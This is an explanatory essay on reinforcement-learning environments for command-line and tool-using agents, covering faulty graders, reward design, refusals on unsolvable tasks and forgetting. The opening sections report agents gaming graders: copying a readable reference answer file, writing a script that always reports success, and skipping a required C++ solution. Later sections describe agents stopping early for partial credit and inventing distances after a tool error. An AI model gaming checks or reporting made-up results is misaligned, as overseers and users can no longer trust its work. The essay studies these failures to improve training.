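Yao and colleagues collected examples of both from TMax, the collection they filtered for RIVER. *Tmax* (2026) presents its method as a cheap way to generate many command-line environments.

In one task, the agent must recover the text of a scrolling news ticker from a video. The grader compares the result with a reference text and requires a similarity of at least 0.85. The agent extracted the frames and pieced together a text that scored only 0.368. It had also found the reference text in a readable file, so it copied that file and earned the full reward.

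In another task, the agent had to replace a program that compares software version numbers. The supplied program was broken and reported success for every input, and the grader checked only that the replacement gave the same results. The agent noticed the fault and wrote a script that always reports success. A third task required a solution written entirely in C++. The agent's C++ program kept timing out, so the agent calculated the answer in Python. The grader confirmed that a C++ program existed and that the answer was right, but never ran the program.

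An agent trained on these rollouts would learn to search for answer files, copy the reference's mistakes and ignore requirements that nobody checks. These habits help in TMax, but searching for an answer file won't work on a customer's computer, because there won't be one.

A grader can also fail correct work over a specific detail. In one task, the agent repaired a Rust text-processing program, and the program's output was exactly right. The agent got no reward because one test searched the source code for the string `is_alphabetic`. The agent had used `is_ascii_alphabetic`, which suited the instruction at least as well. Another grader used 0.664815 as the correct result of a formula that gives 0.664799.

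The effect of a false failure depends on the other rollouts in the group. If the grader rejects all eight, GRPO has no differences to learn from, so the task wastes computing time but does no harm. The Rust test is worse because some rollouts will happen to use the expected function. GRPO then makes those solutions more likely and equally good ones less likely, so the agent learns a preference that matters only under this grader.

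False passes do the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose an agent finds a shortcut in 2% of its rollouts. About one pass in 26 is false if the agent also solves the task honestly in 50% of rollouts, but half are false if it does so in only 2%. GRPO makes this worse because it reinforces a pass most strongly when it is the only one in its group.

### Auditing the graders

Yao and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to audit TMax and two other collections of environments for faults before training. For each environment, the model read the instruction, the grader and the setup files, without running anything. It judged whether an agent that followed the instruction would pass, and whether the grader checked that the work was correct.

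| Collection | No fault found | Grader too weak |
|---|---|---|
| TMax | 35.8% | 40.4% |
| TermiGen | 10.1% | 51.4% |
| TerminalTraj | 3.3% | 67.2% |

Weak graders were the most common fault in all three. Other environments lacked files the task needed, gave away the answer, or had graders that contradicted the instruction.

The audit also makes mistakes. Yao and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge 120 of the TMax environments without seeing the first verdicts. It agreed with the audit on 94 of the 105 environments the audit had called faulty, but on only 6 of the 15 the audit had called sound. Because 15 is a small sample, the true rate of agreement on environments called sound could be anywhere from about 16% to 68%. Even so, the audit probably missed many faulty graders.

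A second filter removed tasks that GPT-5.4 failed in both attempts, which reduced the number of environments from roughly 5,150 to about 3,500. This filter should catch impossible tasks and graders that reject correct work, but it can't catch weak graders, because a strong model will usually pass those too. The remaining faults are therefore more likely to produce false passes than false failures.

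### What filtering gained

RIVER's filtered environments produced gains that were on average 106% larger on Terminal-Bench-Lite and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1 than those from the full TMax collection. These percentages are relative, so they are hard to interpret without the underlying scores.

The model card *TMax 2B* gives scores for training on the full collection. On Terminal-Bench-Lite, the 2-billion-parameter model rose from 5.7 to 11.8 and the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 31.8 to 42.6. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the 2-billion-parameter model rose from 1.9 to 4.2. If the average ratios applied to this smaller model, with filtering it would score about 18.3 instead of 11.8 on Terminal-Bench-Lite, and 4.9 instead of 4.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The 2.1 difference is less than one task out of 89.

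Yao and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by training Qwen3-8B on the filtered environments and, separately, on 3,500 environments chosen at random from TMax. The table gives average scores over three seeds.

| Qwen3-8B | Terminal-Bench-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench-Pro | TerminalWorld-Verified | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.8 | 2.2 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 5.7 |
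| After supervised fine-tuning | 11.3 | 6.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 12.5 |
| Then RL on random environments | 18.6 | 8.2 | 23.7 | 20.3 | 17.7 |
| Then RL on filtered environments | 21.8 | 9.7 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 19.4 |

Reinforcement learning added 6.9 points with the filtered environments and 5.2 points with the random ones. The random set therefore produced about three-quarters of the filtered set's gain, even though the audit found that most of its environments were faulty. The 1.7-point difference is about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence with only three seeds. The filtered run also included a small penalty for repeating commands. If the random run didn't, the penalty may account for part of the difference.

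Filtering probably helps, but faulty graders did not ruin training. *Tmax* trained a 9-billion-parameter model to 33% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 without RIVER's filter. This makes sense because an agent that does the task properly will also pass a weak grader. Weak graders become more dangerous when the shortcut is easier for the agent than the task.

Some checks take little enough effort to run on every environment, such as SynthAPI's test of each grader on an unsolved and a solved database. The news-ticker task could pass that check, so developers also need to keep reference answers where the agent can't read them. When the task is to write a program, the grader should run it on inputs the agent hasn't seen, and should not require particular wording in the source code unless the instruction specifies it.

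### Binary rewards and groups without signal

With a binary reward, a rollout earns 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise. This is simple and hard to satisfy by accident, but it often leaves GRPO with nothing to compare. If each rollout succeeds with probability $q$, the chance that all $G$ rollouts in a group get the same reward is

$$q^G + (1-q)^G.$$

The chance that all eight rollouts of a task fail is 43% at a success rate of 10% and 66% at 5%. Sixteen rollouts would reduce these figures to 19% and 44%, but would double the compute for each task.

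A partial reward gives credit for each check that a rollout passes, so it can rank attempts that all fail. Failed attempts are often nearly right. In Surge AI's coding study, Mehta and colleagues found that the starting model's median failed run on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. A binary reward would give that run the same score as an empty submission.

Partial credit makes each check matter more. Suppose seven rollouts pass 3 of 12 checks and one passes 4. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the slightly better rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone complete solution would get under a binary reward. If the fourth check tests only whether a certain file exists, a rollout can pass it by creating an empty file. A binary reward would give that rollout nothing unless it also passed the stricter checks.

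### When partial credit taught agents to stop early

Yao and colleagues found this problem in an early experiment on TermiGen, before they had developed their filter. Only a tenth of TermiGen's environments later passed the audit, although its developers had used them to collect demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, where a weak grader may matter less. The partial reward was

$$r = 0.5 \times (\text{share of tests passed}) + 0.5 \times [\text{all tests passed}],$$

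where the bracket is 1 for a complete solution and 0 otherwise. Passing eight of ten tests therefore earns 0.4, and passing all ten earns 1.

They compared this reward with a binary one, starting from two models. One had undergone supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a narrow set of about 13,600 rollouts, in which the agent almost never ran code or installed software. The other had undergone SFT on a diverse set of about 78,000 rollouts.

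| Starting point | Reward | What happened during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow SFT | Partial | Training reward and held-in scores rose, but external scores fell |
| Narrow SFT | Binary | No separate account in the text |
| Diverse SFT | Partial | External scores rose |
| Diverse SFT | Binary | External scores rose |

In the first condition, the agent's output became shorter during training. Yao and colleagues read its rollouts and concluded that it was mainly passing some of the tests and then declaring the task finished. A held-in test would not have revealed the problem, because the habit worked there too.

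A simple calculation shows why stopping early could pay. Suppose an agent has passed eight of ten tests, and that further work will either complete the task or break something and leave only four tests passing. Stopping earns 0.4. If the chance of completing the task is $p$, continuing earns on average

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0.2,$$

which is more than 0.4 only if $p$ is above 25%. Under a binary reward, stopping earns nothing, so the agent always does better by continuing.

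This would also explain why the starting point mattered. An agent with few skills rarely completes a task, so it earns more by taking partial credit, while a more capable agent has good reason to continue. Yao and colleagues give a similar explanation. However, the diverse set was almost six times as large as the narrow one, so the amount of fine-tuning may have mattered as well as the variety. The effect of partial credit is also uncertain, since the most direct evidence would be a comparison of the two rewards from the narrow start.

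### Protecting what already works

Partial credit creates another problem in software, because an agent may add a new feature by breaking an old one. In Surge AI's coding study, Mehta and colleagues prevented this trade with a gate. Each repository task has $N_F$ checks of the requested change and $N_P$ tests of existing behaviour. If $F_j$ is the score on requested check $j$ and $P_i$ is 1 when existing test $i$ passes, the reward is

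$$R = \Big[\text{all } P_i = 1\Big] \times \frac{1}{N_F}\sum_{j=1}^{N_F} F_j.$$

The bracket is 1 if every existing test passes and 0 if any fails. For a task with 12 requested checks, the three kinds of reward compare as follows.

| Result of the rollout | Binary | Partial, without a gate | Partial, with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 12 checks, nothing broken | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 11 of 12 checks, nothing broken | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
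| 12 of 12 checks, one existing test broken | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 of 12 checks, nothing broken | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Because of the gate, no number of new checks can make up for a broken feature. Without it, the rollout in the third row would earn as much as a perfect one. Mehta and colleagues also hid the tests of the requested change, so the agent couldn't write code to fit particular test cases and had to decide from the specification what to test.

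The gate doesn't remove the incentive to stop early. An agent that passes 3 of 12 checks already has a reward of 0.25, and more work might break an existing test and reduce that reward to zero. All six external scores rose, which suggests that this incentive did not dominate training, perhaps because the starting model was already a strong coder.

Unreliable tests are a more practical danger. If a repository has 100 existing tests and each fails at random once in a thousand runs, a gate that requires them all to pass will give a reward of zero to 9.5% of perfect solutions. Developers can reduce this risk by running the existing tests many times on the reference solution and dropping any that fail.

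The study had no run without the gate, so it doesn't show how much the gate contributed. The 700 terminal tasks had no existing tests and gave partial credit without a gate. A useful test would be to train a second copy of the model without the gate and count how often each copy breaks existing behaviour in unfamiliar repositories.

### Rewarding effort

Surge AI's earlier office study went further and rewarded some attempts that had achieved nothing. Mehta and colleagues gave partial credit for the share of criteria met, $r_g$. When that share was below one half, they also set a minimum based on effort:

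$$e = 0.05 \times \min(\text{tool calls}, 6) + 0.05 \times [\text{ended normally}] + 0.05 \times [\text{more than three different tools}]$$

The reward was then the larger of $r_g$ and $e$, which made $e$ a minimum reward. This minimum can't exceed 0.40, and it doesn't raise the reward of a rollout that meets half the criteria or more.

In a test with four attempts per task, only 16.8% of tasks had a fully successful attempt, but 82.7% had at least one attempt that earned some reward. The second figure overstates the benefit of partial credit, because GRPO gets no signal from a group whose attempts all earn the same reward, such as 0.40.

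The minimum also hides some real progress. An agent that makes six calls with four different tools and ends normally earns 0.40 whether it meets none of ten criteria or four of them, so the reward doesn't distinguish better from worse among weak attempts that show this much effort. However, the incentive to make calls just to look busy ends at six, which makes the reward harder to exploit than one that increased with every call.

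Scores by category give some idea of how much this reward contributed to the study's transfer results. In an earlier evaluation of the same model, office tasks had the largest gain of any Toolathlon category, from 0.0% to 16.5%, and simply starting and finishing more tasks could have contributed to it. Mehta and colleagues point out that this explanation is less convincing for the rise in finance scores from 25.0% to 35.1%.

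They had also tried rewarding the opening parts of rollouts. The agent learned to produce openings that scored well instead of completing tasks, just as it had earned reward on TermiGen before finishing the work. They therefore abandoned this method and scored each complete rollout once.

### Tasks that can't be solved

All these rewards are designed as if every task had a solution. If a necessary tool is broken or the user has left out a vital fact, the agent should say so, but a grader that checks only for the correct answer will mark an honest report as a failure.

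The reward that Lv and colleagues used for their GRPO agent favoured guessing over reporting a broken tool. Only a fifth of the reward was for format, so an agent that reported a broken tool in the right format could earn at most 0.2, while one that guessed in the right format would earn 0.2, and more if the guess was correct. Every training task was solvable, so training could never teach the agent that refusing is sometimes correct.

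Lv and colleagues tested whether an agent would refuse to answer when a necessary tool returned a fatal error and no other tool could do the job. A language model judged whether the agent had refused. The starting model refused in 12.2% of cases. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the rate was between 0.0% and 0.3% at all four checkpoints. They show the GRPO agent's rate only in a chart and describe its ability to refuse as limited.

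The two trained agents failed differently when the distance tool was unavailable. The SFT agent ignored the error and said that it had calculated a distance of 10,343.2 metres. The GRPO agent did not refuse reliably, even when it recognised the error. In one rollout, it acknowledged that the tool was unavailable, but then assumed a distance of "approximately 10000 meters" and gave 10,000 as its final answer. In another, it correctly answered that it could not calculate the distance.

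Missing information caused similar behaviour. In one test, the request gave only one of the second location's two coordinates. The GRPO agent filled the gap with the first location's latitude and returned 8,312 metres, with no warning in the final answer.

Lv and colleagues tried to correct this in the SFT agent by adding rollouts in which a tool fails permanently and the agent declines to answer. The table shows the results after 800 steps. Again, 30% of the rollouts were altered in every row except the first.

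| Added to ordinary SFT | Refusal rate after a fatal error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2% |
| Unsolvable tasks | 99.2% |
| Unexpected feedback with a way to recover | 1.7% |
| Rewritten tool names and descriptions | 2.1% |
| All three | 99.6% |

The agent learned when to give up only from examples of unsolvable tasks, not from learning to recover from errors. The agent trained on all three kinds of change lost only about 5% of its normal accuracy when an error named a replacement tool, so it had not learned to refuse after every error.

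This remedy is promising, but the agent saw fatal errors in both training and the test, so its near-perfect rate doesn't show that it would notice a missing fact in a request. Lv and colleagues also didn't try the remedy with reinforcement learning, where the agent must refuse on its own before the reward can reinforce refusal. At the starting model's refusal rate of 12.2%, about 65% of groups of eight would contain at least one refusal, compared with fewer than 1% at the 0.1% rate typical of the SFT agent. A developer who plans to fine-tune first should therefore include some refusals in the demonstrations.

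Rewarding refusals can also teach the agent to give up on hard tasks. Suppose 10% of a set of similar-looking tasks are unsolvable, and the agent completes only 5% of the rest. If a correct refusal and a completed task each earn 1, refusing every task earns an average of 0.10, while always attempting them earns 0.045. The grader can discourage this by requiring the agent to identify the obstacle, such as the tool that failed. The developer should also measure how often the agent refuses hard but solvable tasks.

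RIVER removes tasks that are impossible as written, which is sensible when the fault is accidental and the grader can't recognise the right response. But filtering also leaves the agent with almost no unsolvable tasks. After removing the accidental cases, a developer can add some deliberately unsolvable tasks, each with a grader that accepts an accurate explanation of why the task can't be done.

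## Choosing the starting model and the order of training

The effect of training in an environment depends on the starting model. Xi and colleagues gave the same BabyAI training to five versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One was the released model, and the other four had already been trained to convergence, each in another environment. The table shows how the BabyAI training changed the models' scores in two other environments.

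| Training before BabyAI | WebShop | Change | TextCraft | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.59 → 10.25 | −18.34 | 33.63 → 39.25 | +5.62 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 → 23.00 | −15.30 | 80.88 → 74.88 | −6.00 |
| ALFWorld | 34.31 → 25.68 | −8.63 | 36.13 → 39.25 | +3.12 |
| SearchQA | 47.07 → 44.36 | −2.71 | 35.25 → 25.00 | −10.25 |
| WebShop | 86.50 → 86.38 | −0.12 | 40.75 → 49.25 | +8.50 |

Training on BabyAI lowered the released model's WebShop score by 18 points but barely lowered the score of the model that had already trained on WebShop. On TextCraft, it raised the score of the model that had trained on WebShop and lowered the score of the one that had trained on SearchQA. Each row comes from one training run, so the smaller changes may be noise.

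The starting model matters because GRPO can only reinforce what the model already does. Two models trained in the same environment produce different rollouts, so they learn different things, and they also start with different abilities that they could lose. A developer can change the starting point by first fine-tuning the model on demonstrations, or by choosing the order of the training environments.

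### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to two starting checkpoints, which shows the effect a round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can have. One checkpoint had first been fine-tuned on rollouts from ScienceWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop, but not Sokoban. The other, the WebShop checkpoint, had not been through this SFT.

| Trained in | Tested on | In warm-up data? | WebShop checkpoint | Fine-tuned checkpoint |
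|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | 34.4 → 15.0 (−56.4%) | 38.3 → 34.0 (−11.2%) |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 20.5 (−20.5%) | 21.9 → 20.0 (−8.7%) |
| ALFWorld | WebShop | Yes | 34.4 → 15.2 (−55.8%) | 38.3 → 30.5 (−20.4%) |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 10.8 (−58.1%) | 21.9 → 17.0 (−22.4%) |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 14.0 (+12.0%) | 14.1 → 9.8 (−30.5%) |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 12.8 (+2.4%) | 14.1 → 9.0 (−36.2%) |

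The third row uses the paper's main results. Its warm-up comparison reports conflicting scores, which would put the fine-tuned checkpoint's drop at 53.5%. The main results support Liu and colleagues' conclusion more strongly, because they show the warm-up preventing more of the loss.

The warm-up reduced the relative loss in all four tests that its data covered, but the benefit is less consistent in the final scores. After Sokoban training, the fine-tuned agent scored 34.0 on WebShop, compared with 15.0 for the other agent. On ALFWorld, the two were almost level, at 20.0 and 20.5 respectively. The fine-tuned agent had lost less on ALFWorld partly because it had started with a lower score.

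The warm-up left out Sokoban, and the fine-tuned checkpoint lost its ability to play it only after reinforcement learning began. Before then, it scored slightly higher on Sokoban than the other checkpoint. Liu and colleagues warn that a warm-up can erase abilities it doesn't cover, but here it seems to have made the ability easier to lose. This interpretation rests on two comparisons in a single environment.

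The amount of warm-up data doesn't explain which abilities survived. Liu and colleagues mixed ScienceWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop data in a ratio of 19:3:1, measured in state-action pairs. WebShop supplied only about 4% of the data, or roughly 140 pairs over 100 training steps of 32 examples each. ScienceWorld supplied 83%, yet the agent's ScienceWorld score fell by 23% to 44% when it later trained in other environments.

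One possible reason is the source of the examples. The ScienceWorld examples came from an expert, while the others were the WebShop checkpoint's own rollouts, including its failures. Training the model on its own rollouts may have established those abilities more firmly than training it on expert examples did. Fine-tuning on the same number of examples from each source would test this.

### Broad and narrow demonstrations

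Yao and colleagues tested which demonstrations work best before reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. They gave Qwen3-8B four different starts and then trained each version on RIVER's filtered environments:

- no fine-tuning
- 13,600 narrow rollouts, mainly from two sources of shell commands and bug fixes
- 13,600 rollouts drawn at random from a more diverse collection
- the full diverse collection of 78,000 rollouts

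The narrow set is the one from the TermiGen experiment, in which the agent almost never ran code. The small diverse set had the same mix of skills as the full one, so it separates the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

The version with no fine-tuning finished with the lowest average score on four external benchmarks. Fine-tuning on the small diverse set showed an advantage over the narrow set only after reinforcement learning, so a developer who compared the fine-tuned checkpoints by score alone would have seen no reason to prefer the diverse set.

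In Yao and colleagues' view, reinforcement learning mainly changes behaviours, not skills. In their 8-billion-parameter model, skills that were rare before reinforcement learning were still rare afterwards. If an agent almost never runs a test suite, GRPO has few chances to reinforce doing so.

Skipping fine-tuning doesn't always ruin the result, though. The TMax developers trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning alone, and it averaged 14.6 on the same four benchmarks. Two other models that were fine-tuned first averaged 14.7 and 14.8. The comparison is rough because all three models used different environments and the harnesses varied.

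### Turning off step-by-step reasoning

A developer can also choose whether the agent writes out its reasoning before each action. Liu and colleagues repeated their training runs without this written reasoning in both training and testing. The table gives success rates, with the held-out scores averaged. The ALFWorld row for the fine-tuned checkpoint averages only WebShop and Sokoban.

| Starting checkpoint | Trained in | Held-in, reasoning on | Held-in, off | Held-out, reasoning on | Held-out, off |
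|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | ALFWorld | 73.0 | 77.0 | 14.6 | 4.2 |
| WebShop | WebShop | 58.0 | 62.0 | 11.8 | 13.0 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | 48.5 | 35.5 | 17.8 | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuned | ALFWorld | 82.5 | 73.2 | 20.2 | 3.8 |
| Fine-tuned | WebShop | 67.0 | 52.8 | 13.3 | 9.3 |
| Fine-tuned | Sokoban | 49.8 | 74.8 | 22.3 | 14.3 |
| Fine-tuned | ScienceWorld | 38.2 | 35.5 | 22.5 | 17.6 |

Without reasoning, the average held-out score was lower in six of the seven runs, while the held-in score was higher in three. The most striking case was the fine-tuned checkpoint trained on Sokoban, where turning reasoning off raised the held-in score by 25 points but lowered the held-out average by 8. Choosing between those two agents by Sokoban score alone would have favoured the one that generalised worse.

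The largest losses came from training on ALFWorld and testing on WebShop, where turning reasoning off lowered the score from 15.2 to 0.8 for one checkpoint and from 30.5 to 1.0 for the other. These two results account for about 40% of the total held-out loss. (The raw scores are the ones to use here, since some of the published relative changes are falls of more than 200%, which is impossible for a success rate.)

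Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent without reasoning learns shortcuts that work only in its training environment. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of training without reasoning from the effect of testing without it. An agent that has to act immediately may do badly in an unfamiliar shop even if training did it no harm. Testing the starting checkpoints without reasoning would show how much of the drop in performance came from training. Until someone runs that test, keeping reasoning on is the safer default, because it rarely reduced performance much in the training environment and usually improved it elsewhere.

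### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

Chu and colleagues argued in early 2025 that reinforcement learning generalises to unseen material, while SFT tends to memorise. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats this as a claim about learning a single task, and adds the question of whether the model keeps its existing abilities. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested that second question with four Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters.

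They trained each model on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). They then measured the average change on the other two tasks, plus a mathematics benchmark and two safety benchmarks. For SFT, a larger Llama model supplied the answers. These are the results for the two larger models, in points.

| Model and training task | SFT: gain on task | SFT: change elsewhere | GRPO: gain on task | GRPO: change elsewhere |
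|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

SFT cost an average of 25 points elsewhere, and GRPO cost less than one.

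The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 6% of attempts and by method B in 2%, and fails in the rest. Reinforcement learning makes A and B more common and failures less common. If an expert's demonstrations all use method C, which the model almost never uses, SFT has to make C very common, and a change that large is more likely to disturb other abilities.

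The two methods can be written as opposite directions of the KL divergence. SFT minimises the first expression below, where $\pi^*$ is the distribution that produced the demonstrations:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_y \pi^*(y)\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ minimises the second, with a different target, $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $r$ is the reward. This target raises the probability of every successful answer by the same factor, so in the example A stays three times as common as B.

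The direction of the divergence doesn't by itself determine how much a model forgets. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues represented old knowledge and a new task as two peaks of a probability distribution. When the model could form only one peak, the SFT objective led to slightly less forgetting. When it could form two, which is closer to a real language model, the reinforcement-learning objective moved one peak to the new task and left the other largely intact.

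Further experiments support the explanation that RL causes less forgetting because it trains on the model's own outputs. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare rollouts within a group, also forgot little, although they learned less. Fine-tuning on correct answers that the model had generated before training still caused severe forgetting. But when Chen and colleagues used the updated model to generate fresh answers at the start of each pass over the data, SFT reached a similar score with little or no forgetting.

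Chen and colleagues' high learning rate may exaggerate the contrast. Their default for fine-tuning on self-generated answers was $10^{-4}$, ten times the rate Yao and colleagues used and twenty times Liu and colleagues'. A lower rate reduced forgetting, but the model then learned less of the new task, even with more passes over the data.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined the internal circuits of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to answer science questions. The model learned the task faster with SFT than with reinforcement learning, but SFT disrupted more of its existing circuits.

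### Limits of the argument

Reinforcement learning can lower a model's scores outside the domains used for training, even if a few benchmarks show little forgetting. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 published models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from, using 16 benchmarks. Scores rose by an average of 2.87 points in the domains used for training and fell by 3.19 points in the others. One 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 elsewhere.

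Different developers trained these models in different ways, so reinforcement learning may not have caused all of the losses. Hu and colleagues therefore trained three copies of one small model with GRPO, each on 40,000 problems of a different kind. Training on mathematics helped with code and vice versa, but neither helped with legal, medical or financial questions.

All of this evidence concerns single answers. Agents can forget much more under reinforcement learning. For example, Liu and colleagues' WebShop checkpoint lost 19 points on WebShop after ALFWorld training. Their study has no matching run with SFT in place of reinforcement learning, so we can't tell which method would have caused less forgetting. The Beijing tool experiments did compare the two methods. Models trained with GRPO handled changed tools better than those trained with SFT, but handled reworded requests worse.

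*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models trained by reinforcement learning alone suddenly stopped producing valid tool calls. The cause was a jump in the probability of a few control tokens, and the models still had the underlying ability to use tools. A sudden collapse in an agent's score is therefore a reason to check its tool-call format before concluding that it has forgotten the skill. Alternating reinforcement learning with SFT made training much more stable, but the models performed worse when the format or content of the test changed.

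*TSRL* (2026) proposes using SFT during reinforcement learning only when a trigger condition is met. It supports this with an upper bound on forgetting that grows with the total change in the model's weights, where changes count more if the model's outputs are more sensitive to them. This total is smaller with selective SFT than with full SFT. The bound relies on approximations that hold only for small weight changes, so it gives a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee less forgetting.

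### One environment after another

Developers who add environments over time need to know whether each new one damages earlier skills. Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on all 20 ordered pairs of their five environments. The agent trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 86.32 on WebShop, almost matching the 86.50 of an agent trained on WebShop alone, and 82.50 on TextCraft, beating the 80.88 of an agent trained on TextCraft alone.

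This pair is better than most. The table shows how much the score in each environment differed, on average, from the score of an agent trained only in that environment.

| Environment | Trained alone | Trained first | Trained second |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 86.5 | −0.6 | −3.7 |
| SearchQA | 46.1 | −0.9 | −4.1 |
| TextCraft | 80.9 | −5.9 | −0.1 |
| ALFWorld | 92.0 | −3.2 | −0.1 |
| BabyAI | 88.8 | +0.7 | −3.7 |

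The agents lost an average of only 2.0 points on the first environment, which fits the claim that reinforcement learning preserves earlier skills. The largest drop was on TextCraft, where the score fell from 80.88 to 71.63 after training on SearchQA.

Xi and colleagues also say that sequential training matches or exceeds single-environment training on the second environment, but their scores don't generally support this. The second environment's score was higher than with single-environment training in only five of the 20 pairs, and it averaged 2.3 points lower. When BabyAI training followed ALFWorld training, for example, the agent's BabyAI score rose only from 72.91 to 75.59.

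The order had a larger effect on environments that the agent never trained in. An agent trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.63 points higher on TextCraft and 10.00 points higher on ALFWorld than one trained in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues attribute this to moving from an environment with detailed feedback to a stricter one with little feedback. But the same agent scored 10.65 points lower on WebShop and 6.60 points lower on SearchQA itself.

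Their explanation also predicts that BabyAI should come before ALFWorld, which is similarly strict. But training in that order gave a held-out average 2.8 points lower than the reverse. With one run per order, the results show that order can matter but don't provide a rule for choosing it.

Xi and colleagues also trained agents on all five environments one after another and compared them with an agent trained on a random mixture. The final scores were similar, although long sequences caused more forgetting on ALFWorld and SearchQA. The study covered only a few of the 120 possible orders. Since every environment was part of training, the comparison does not measure transfer to new ones.

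### Weak and strong starting models

Whether a model is weak or strong depends on its tasks. Llama-3.1-8B could learn ALFWorld directly but not ScienceWorld, and Surge AI's researchers needed demonstrations to prepare a 122-billion-parameter model for their office tasks. The simplest way to check whether a starting model is strong enough is to run it several times on each training task and count the tasks on which every attempt fails.

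For a weak model, the best-supported start is a short round of SFT on varied demonstrations. These should cover the basic skills that the training tasks need and include some examples of every other ability the developer wants to keep. The model's own rollouts are a sensible source for those examples. The developer should test the resulting checkpoint on the held-out environments before starting reinforcement learning, so that any damage from SFT is not attributed to reinforcement learning.

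A strong model can usually go straight to reinforcement learning, as Yao and colleagues recommend. Surge AI's Corecraft and coding studies both did this with very large models, and the models' external scores rose. Neither study included a version with SFT first, so they show that such models don't need it, but not that it would harm them.

Mixing the environments is a reasonable default when they are all available at the start, because the developer doesn't need to choose an order. When new environments arrive later, the developer can train on them in sequence, retest the agent on the earlier ones after each stage, and add some of the old tasks back if its scores on them fall.

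## Reading behaviour for signs of overfitting

A lower score in an old environment shows that training did harm, but developers have to read the rollouts to find out what the agent now does differently. One agent can lose ten points because it ignores error messages and another can lose as many because it gives up early, and these problems need different remedies.

### Comparing rollouts in pairs

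A developer who reads only the trained agent's rollouts will blame training for habits that the starting model already had. The comparison therefore needs both models:

1. Run both on the same held-out tasks, with the same harness, limits and sampling settings.
2. Pair the rollouts by task, and sort the pairs into four groups: both solved, both failed, newly solved and newly failed.
3. Define the behaviours of interest precisely enough for a program to count them, and count them in every pair.
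4. Take a random sample from each group, hide the model's name and the final score, and have someone describe how each rollout went.
5. Treat any suspected cause as a guess until an experiment has changed it and measured the effect.

Hiding the score matters because a reader who knows that a rollout failed will look for a mistake and find one, and successful rollouts contain mistakes too. The definitions should also come before the counting, because long rollouts contain enough detail to support almost any explanation.

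Language models can do much of the reading, but they are unreliable at fine distinctions. When Yao and colleagues had a second model check their audit of training environments, the two models mostly agreed on whether an environment was faulty. But they chose the same verdict, out of eight, in only 22.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement arose because one environment can have several faults. A rollout can also have several faults, so models that classify rollouts may disagree for the same reason.

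The experiment in the last step can be small. If an agent seems to depend on a hint, such as BabyAI's list of actions, the developer can remove the hint. If repeated commands seem to cause failures, the harness can block them.

### Why newly solved tasks give a biased picture

In Surge AI's office study, Ritchie and colleagues read only tasks that the starting model failed and the trained model solved: 12 held-in tasks, 77 from SWE-Bench Pro and 14 from Toolathlon. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the earliest point where the starting model went wrong in each task, and the researchers checked its reports against the rollouts. They chose these 103 cases to see what the new successes looked like, and they warn that the cases don't show how common each behaviour is.

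The published scores on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks, together with those 77 cases, imply the following split:

| | Trained model failed | Trained model solved |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model failed | 504 | 77 |
| Starting model solved | 35 | 115 |

These figures depend on the 77 cases coming from the runs behind the published scores. That isn't certain, because the study counts 12 newly solved held-in tasks, while the trained model's published held-in score amounts to 11 solved tasks in total.

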